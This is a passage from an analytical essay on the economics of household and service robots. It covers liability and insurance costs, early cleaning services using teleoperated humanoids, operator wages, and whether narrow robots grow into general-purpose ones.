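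A care home would normally have commercial insurance, but that may have gaps too. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. Insurers and robot makers could argue over whether the exclusions apply to a robot control model that generates movements, especially one like π0.7 that also uses generated pictures.

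Chinese insurers have sold cover for humanoid robots since 2025, both for damage to the robot and for injuries it causes. Most of their customers are presumably businesses, since few families own a humanoid. Very little public information exists on the cost of insuring one in a private home, and an insurer would have almost no claims to base a price on.

### What liability adds to each hour

The expected cost of serious injuries is easy to calculate once somebody knows how often they happen. If they occur at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour and each costs $D$, the cost per hour is

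$$c = \lambda D$$

In the table, each injury costs $5 million. The last column adds the earlier hardware cost of $6.67 an hour, for a robot that works 1,000 hours a year.

| One serious injury every | Liability per hour | Liability per robot each year | Hardware and liability per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million hours | $0.50 | $500 | $7.17 |
| 1 million hours | $5 | $5,000 | $11.67 |
| 100,000 hours | $50 | $50,000 | $56.67 |

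Liability hardly affects the price at the lowest rate, but at the highest it costs more than seven times as much as the robot, which would make the robot too expensive to buy for folding laundry.

Driving gives some idea of how demanding these rates are. Assuming an average speed of 25 mph, Waymo's crash figures imply one crash with a serious injury or death per roughly 190,000 hours of human driving, and one per 3.6 million hours of Waymo's driving. A robot would have to be nearly three times as safe per hour as Waymo to reach the 50-cent rate. A light robot that folds shirts may achieve that, but it is a high standard for one that cooks and runs baths.

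A new robot also has no safety record to show an insurer. Even after a million hours without a serious injury, the true rate could be as high as three per million hours, which would cost $15 an hour. An insurer might charge less, but it would want some protection against bad luck and would have to cover its expenses. If it pays out 60 cents of every dollar it collects, the 50-cent risk costs 83 cents to insure.

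The robot described earlier, which made an irreversible mistake about every 100 days, would make one in roughly 270 hours of work. If the average mistake cost $100, that would add another 37 cents an hour.

Harm caused by a household robot has costs even where nobody is legally liable. If a robot burns a resident who can't claim from anyone, the resident pays for the injury, and the robot looks cheaper than it is.

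### Does liability favour narrow robots?

The maker of a robot vacuum has to foresee how people use vacuums, but a company that advertises a robot for any household task would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee someone using the robot to help with a bath. Each new ability also allows new kinds of misuse. For example, someone could tell a robot that can carry a kettle to take it to a toddler. General-purpose robots therefore expose their makers to more claims, which gives them a reason to permit only a short list of tasks.

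A maker can decide which tasks to offer by comparing liability with savings for each one. At one $5 million scald per million baths, liability costs $5 a bath. If the robot saves 15 minutes of a care worker's time at $20 an hour, the saving is also $5, and the bath isn't worth offering. With the thermometer, liability falls to 50 cents and the bath becomes worthwhile. Folding a shirt has almost no liability cost, so the maker can offer it from the start.

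The robot's software has to refuse tasks that aren't on the permitted list, or its body has to be incapable of them. If the manual permits only laundry but the robot will still run a bath for anyone who asks, the maker hasn't done much to narrow the foreseeable use. A maker can start with a general-purpose body and model, lock most tasks, and unlock them as the evidence improves, although each major unlocking could count as a substantial modification.

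Household mistakes are often cheaper than crashes, which helps general-purpose robots. If a robot breaks a $10 plate once a week, its maker can pay for every plate at little cost. But rare, severe mistakes matter more than the average one. At the rate in the bath example, one scald costs as much as half a million plates.

Liability can also encourage safer design instead of delay. A maker that has to pay for burns will fit the $20 thermometer because it saves $1,350 in expected claims. Without that liability, the maker might leave it out to save $20. Keeping the robot off the market would also avoid the claims, but the maker would lose all the income from folding shirts. Waymo has expanded quickly in a country where injured people sue readily, which suggests that liability doesn't stop a company with a good safety record.

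This reply works best where a cheap safeguard exists. There is no $20 part that stops a robot from handing over the wrong tablets or wiping a chopping board it should have washed. A maker facing strict liability will probably delay offering those tasks, and it should do so until it has better evidence of the robot's judgement.

Liability also works only if the victim can trace the harm to its cause and the company can pay for it. Food poisoning, for example, is hard to trace. A start-up with $1 million in the bank can't pay a $5 million claim, so it has less reason than a large company to spend money on preventing harm. Compulsory insurance would correct much of this problem, because the start-up would have to persuade an insurer that its robot was safe before selling it.

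## Which robots are deployed first, and why?

Robot vacuums and lawn mowers reached homes first and are by far the most common household robots. Hart (2026), in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*, compares the roughly 7,000 humanoids that IFR counted in 2025 with tens of millions of robot vacuums shipped. In workplaces, many service robots are wheeled machines that move goods, and hotels and care homes use similar ones to carry meals and linen.

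Household humanoids are less common than videos make them look, so it helps to separate robots people can buy or hire from those still on order or under test.

| Status in early December 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| On general sale | Robot vacuums and mowers |
| Working for business customers | Agility's warehouse humanoids, Weave's laundry folders, Actor's wheel loader |
| Cleaning homes as a new service | Tau Robotics and Gatsby in San Francisco, 58.com in Beijing and Shenzhen |
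| On preorder | 1X's NEO |
| Under test | Figure's humanoids in unfamiliar homes, Tesla's Optimus |

Humanoids should be deployed in warehouses before homes, because warehouses have flat floors, trained staff and the same few kinds of bin, but warehouses have used them very little so far. Agility earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Nine sites have committed to using its humanoids, but its flagship customer has only three robots. One buyer with ties to Agility has ordered 1,000 robots for $300 million, for delivery from 2027. If that pays only for the robots, each costs $300,000, or 15 times as much as a NEO home robot.

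Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids last year and that only a few thousand are working. By contrast, the bank Barclays, cited in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, puts the number deployed in 2025 at 15,000, with 90% of them in industrial settings. Agility's accounts fit Zhou's estimate better, and so does IDC's finding that most humanoids went into performances, education and similar uses.

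### Cleaning homes in San Francisco

*Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, Frandino's October report for Reuters, describes a San Francisco company betting that humanoids can cope with cluttered homes, where earlier automation struggled. Two start-ups in the city sell robot house cleaning. Gatsby launched in May, and Tau Robotics opened to selected applicants in late July.

Tau's robots vacuum, wipe counters, scrub toilets, take out rubbish and clear light clutter. According to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*, they don't climb ladders, work outdoors or touch biohazards, medication or cash, and an adult must stay home for the whole visit. These rules remove several of the dangers that would be hardest to insure.

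Tau charges $30 per robot for a one-hour cleaning session. It usually sends two robots, according to *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026), so a typical visit costs $60. *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026) reports that the company cleaned more than 50 homes in about its first month, and its pilot is open to 1,000 households.

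Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, told ABC News that a person operates each of the company's humanoid robots from a central location, with help from AI, because current AI can't fully control a humanoid (*San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots*, 2026). Koch also says that people mostly decide where to vacuum, so CBS News makes the robots sound more independent than they are when it describes the operators as supervisors who step in when a robot gets stuck.

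Tau admits that its robots are slower and less capable than a human cleaner, and they can't walk upstairs. Tammie Siew, a customer, found their stumbling almost endearing and compared it to watching a child. But Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, told CBS News that a fallen humanoid may thrash about as it gets up and hit somebody, and that nobody should want one near a baby. Tau's operators can trigger a safety mode that makes the robot lie down. This is better than cutting the power, but it works only if the robot can still balance.

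Tau probably loses money at $30 an hour. Each robot costs $50,000 to make. If it lasts three years and works 2,000 paid hours a year, the hardware costs $8.33 an hour. An operator might earn $20 an hour, which leaves $1.67 for the minivan, its driver, repairs and insurance. A robot that spends much of its day in traffic will probably work fewer than 2,000 paid hours a year, which would raise the hardware cost per hour.

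The service makes more sense as a way to collect training data while customers pay much of the cost. Min reports that Tau records every session through cameras on the robot's head and wrists, and keeps the recordings indefinitely unless the customer asks Tau to delete them. The amount is still small, about 100 hours if two robots attended each of the first 50 visits. Koch wants to do 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027, which would supply about 2,000 robot-hours a week. Generalist was already adding five times that much in late 2025, although its recordings came from people wearing devices and Tau's come from robots in real homes.

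Gatsby instead uses other companies' robots and charges a flat $150 per clean, while professional cleaners typically charge $150 to $300 (Payne, 2026, *Gatsby first humanoid residential cleaning in US*). At that price, it competes directly with human cleaners. Koch told ABC News that many of Tau's first customers had no cleaner before, so the service "just makes the market bigger".

### A cleaner and a robot in China

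The Chinese platform 58.com sends a human cleaner along with the robot, a Quanta X1 Pro, which has wheels and mechanical arms and comes from the company X Square. Oman Observer's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) describes a visit to one home, where the cleaner, Lin Meiqiong, scrubbed the floors while the robot picked up rubbish and slowly folded clothes. Lin said it "reduced the workload a bit", but she still did most of the cleaning herself. Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *China's first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* (2026) describes a similar visit, where a robot tidied shoes, tabletops and toys.

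A cleaner in the room can pick up whatever the robot drops, and the wheeled base is much less likely to fall on anyone than a walking humanoid. But somebody has to pay for both of them. If the cleaner costs $w$ an hour and the robot costs $c$, the pair is cheaper than the cleaner alone only if the robot shortens the visit by a share $s$ of at least

$$s = \frac{c}{w+c}$$

If the robot costs $4 an hour, it has to save about 17% of the time to break even when working with a cleaner who costs $20 an hour, and 40% with one who costs $6. Reducing the workload "a bit" probably isn't enough where wages are low. As with Tau, the service may be worth running mainly for the recordings.

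### NEO is still on order

1X offers NEO for $20,000 with priority delivery in 2026, or for $499 a month with later delivery. In July the company still planned to reach American homes at the end of the year, according to Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*. No delivery to a customer appears to have been reported by early December. 1X's factory can build 10,000 robots in its first year, and the company aims to make more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. Factory capacity is a poor guide to how many homes will have a NEO, let alone how many of those robots will work by themselves.

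According to The Robot Report, 1X promises that from the first day NEO will open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights. Owners can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely through a chore it doesn't know. They can also mark rooms as off limits, and the software can blur people's faces. Fortune (2025) reports that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it in 2025. It has presumably improved since.

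Figure's results better show what a household humanoid can do alone. Its Helix 2.5 model succeeded at 56% of tasks across 30 unfamiliar homes in September, Hart reports. It succeeded at making beds 67% of the time and at tidying toys 40% of the time. At the overall rate, a robot given 20 tasks a day would fail at about nine.

Tesla isn't ready to deliver its Optimus robot either. Musk blames the robot's hands, durability and AI for the delay to late 2027, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026).

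### One model, many narrow machines

Physical Intelligence's partners use general-purpose software for narrow jobs. In Utah, a wheel loader automated by Actor loads material into a dump truck with nobody in the cab. Other partners include a dairy business, the cooking-robot company CloudChef, and Weave, which makes a stationary laundry-folding robot called Isaac. The BBC's *Eggie, Neo, Isaac and Memo are domestic robots* found seven Isaacs folding clothes autonomously for laundromats around San Francisco, at about 90 seconds per T-shirt.

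The failures were specific to each job. Physical Intelligence lists an inside-out garment, an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop and a part that landed in the wrong position. Most of the newer projects ran the model in the cloud, and some had trouble with their network connections. A laundry-folding robot can pause when its connection drops, but a loader with a raised bucket can't always do so safely.

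The partnerships show that one family of models can help many kinds of machine, but not yet that anybody will pay much for it. Physical Intelligence has no revenue, according to Bloomberg's sources cited in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). But its rival Skild AI said in September that its revenue had passed $100 million a year, so there is at least some demand for robot software.

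### What a remote operator adds

Teleoperation lets a company sell a service before the robot's policy can do the whole job. When the robot fails to pick up a sock, a remote operator takes over and the customer still gets a tidy floor. The recording is also unusually useful for training, because it shows how to recover from a situation the policy couldn't handle. But the company has to pay the operator, and the customer has to let a stranger see into their home.

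If an operator earns $w$ an hour and supervises $k$ robots, supervision costs $w/k$ per robot-hour. At a wage of $20 an hour, supervision costs $20 per robot-hour with one robot and $4 with five.

One operator can cover five robots only if they seldom need help at the same time. If each robot needs help 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once about 8% of the time. If each needs help 20% of the time, requests will overlap 26% of the time, and the total help needed would fill the operator's entire shift. Each robot must also be able to wait safely for its turn.

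Operators' wages could be a serious problem for 1X's $499-a-month subscription. At $20 an hour, the fee pays for about 25 hours of an operator's time and leaves nothing for the robot. If NEO works 83 hours a month (1,000 a year), it has to do at least 70% of that without help for the fee to cover the wages. If 10,000 NEOs each needed an hour of help a day, 1X would need 1,250 operators working eight-hour shifts every day.

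### Three robots compared

The next table combines these wages with hardware, repair and liability costs. The hardware costs come from the earlier calculations for a $500 vacuum, a $7,500 laundry folder and a $20,000 humanoid. The folder is assumed to work 4,000 hours a year for 18 months, and the humanoid 1,000 hours a year for three years. An asterisk marks a cost that is itself assumed.

| Cost per hour | Vacuum at home | Laundry robot in a business | Humanoid at home, one operator each | Humanoid at home, one operator for five |
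|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $0.50 | $1.25 | $6.67 | $6.67 |
| Supervision | $0.00 | $4.00* | $20.00* | $4.00* |
| Repair | $0.10* | $0.75* | $1.00* | $1.00* |
| Expected liability | $0.01* | $0.50* | $5.00* | $5.00* |
| Total | $0.61 | $6.50 | $32.67 | $16.67 |

(The liability figures assume that a $5 million injury happens once in 500 million hours with the vacuum, 10 million with the laundry robot and one million with the humanoid. The table leaves out electricity, software and profit.)

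A humanoid with its own operator costs about as much as Tau charges, and most of that cost is wages. Halving the price of the robot would save $3.33 an hour, while sharing the operator among five robots would save $16. Better autonomy is therefore worth far more to these services than cheaper motors. Once robots share operators, liability becomes one of the biggest remaining costs.

The laundry robot is cheap to run but slow. At Isaac's 90 seconds per T-shirt, it folds 40 an hour, so each shirt costs about 16 cents. A worker who earns $20 an hour and takes 30 seconds per shirt (also an assumption) costs about 17 cents. The robot saves almost nothing until it gets faster or needs less supervision. Without the $4 an hour for an operator, the cost falls to about 6 cents a shirt. A laundromat may get close to that cost if its staff are already in the room and can free a jammed sleeve in a few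 seconds.

### Does the expected order hold?

These costs suggest that robots should arrive first where the task is narrow, trained staff are nearby, the machine is slow and light, and the company that runs the robot also owns it. A company with a fleet can keep each robot busy, replace a broken hand overnight and insure them all together, none of which a family with one robot can do.

Weave's folders fit this order well. Several other cases don't:

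- Robot vacuums have untrained owners and no staff at all. They succeeded anyway because they can do so little harm.
- Actor's loader is neither light nor harmless, but its task is narrow and a site manager can keep people out of its way.
- Tau and Gatsby took on fairly general housework in private homes within months of launching. Tau did it by employing an operator for every robot.
- Agility's humanoids do narrow work around trained staff, yet hardly any are in use. Carts and conveyors can move many of the same bins, probably for much less money.

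The conditions can therefore partly replace each other. For example, a harmless robot doesn't need trained staff, and a dangerous one can work where nobody else goes. A company with enough money can also, for a while, pay people to help a robot whose work isn't limited to a narrow task. But Agility's experience suggests that meeting most of the conditions only makes a robot easier to deploy. The customer still needs a reason to choose it over a cheaper machine.

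NEO will be the hardest test of the expected order of deployment, because it is a general-purpose robot that untrained families will own. The main points in its favour are its soft body and remote help. If thousands of families are still using theirs a year after delivery, that order will need revising.

### From folding shirts to running a house

Levine favours a narrow first job because robots would sooner start collecting the data they need to improve. He told Patel that the scope would then grow, so a robot that at first made coffee might later run the whole coffee shop. He compared this to coding assistants, which began by completing a single function and now write much larger pieces of software.

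Patel objected that chatbots haven't learned every job from their millions of users. Levine replied that a feedback loop involving people already exists, because companies study what their models do and then change them. Physical Intelligence's partners do much the same when they use failures to decide what to record next. This improves the robots, but each round takes engineers' time, so improvement won't automatically speed up as more robots go into service.

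A robot built for one household task may not develop into a general-purpose one. iRobot began selling the Roomba vacuum in 2002 and eventually went bankrupt without having turned it into a robot that could do general housework. The example is a little unfair, because a vacuum has no arms and can't record how to pick up a cup, and for most of that time nobody had a model that could have learned much from such recordings.

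A company that builds a laundry-folding robot could still end up with a specialised product, even though the robot has arms. Isaac is stationary, so it can't tidy a bedroom whatever its software learns. Laundromats will pay for faster shirt folding, which gives engineers a good reason to spend another year on shirts. The folding data may not help much with other chores. In the simulated experiments described earlier, practising a single task made a policy worse at picking up unfamiliar objects.

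Physical Intelligence has a plausible way round this, because each partner can stick to a narrow set of tasks while the shared model learns from all the partners. But the partners must let Physical Intelligence train on their recordings, and a laundry company that has paid to work out how to handle inside-out garments may not want its competitors to get the solution in the next update.

Tau has reversed Levine's order by starting with varied work and having people do the parts the robot can't. Every visit provides recordings from another home, which should be more useful for general housework than recordings of another thousand shirts. But every visit also adds to the wage bill, so the service can expand profitably only if its robots need steadily less help. Koch expects to phase out the operators around 2028 or 2029, but Goldberg told CBS News that the science will take another decade.

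The best measure of this would be how many minutes of each working hour a person spends steering the robot. If that fell from 60 to six for Tau's robots, one operator could cover five of them with few delays. Companies have little reason to publish the number while it is high. KQED reports on a proposal in San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, to use permits to track commercial humanoids and help officials assess risks such as fires and job losses. Officials could also use the permits to collect steering times.
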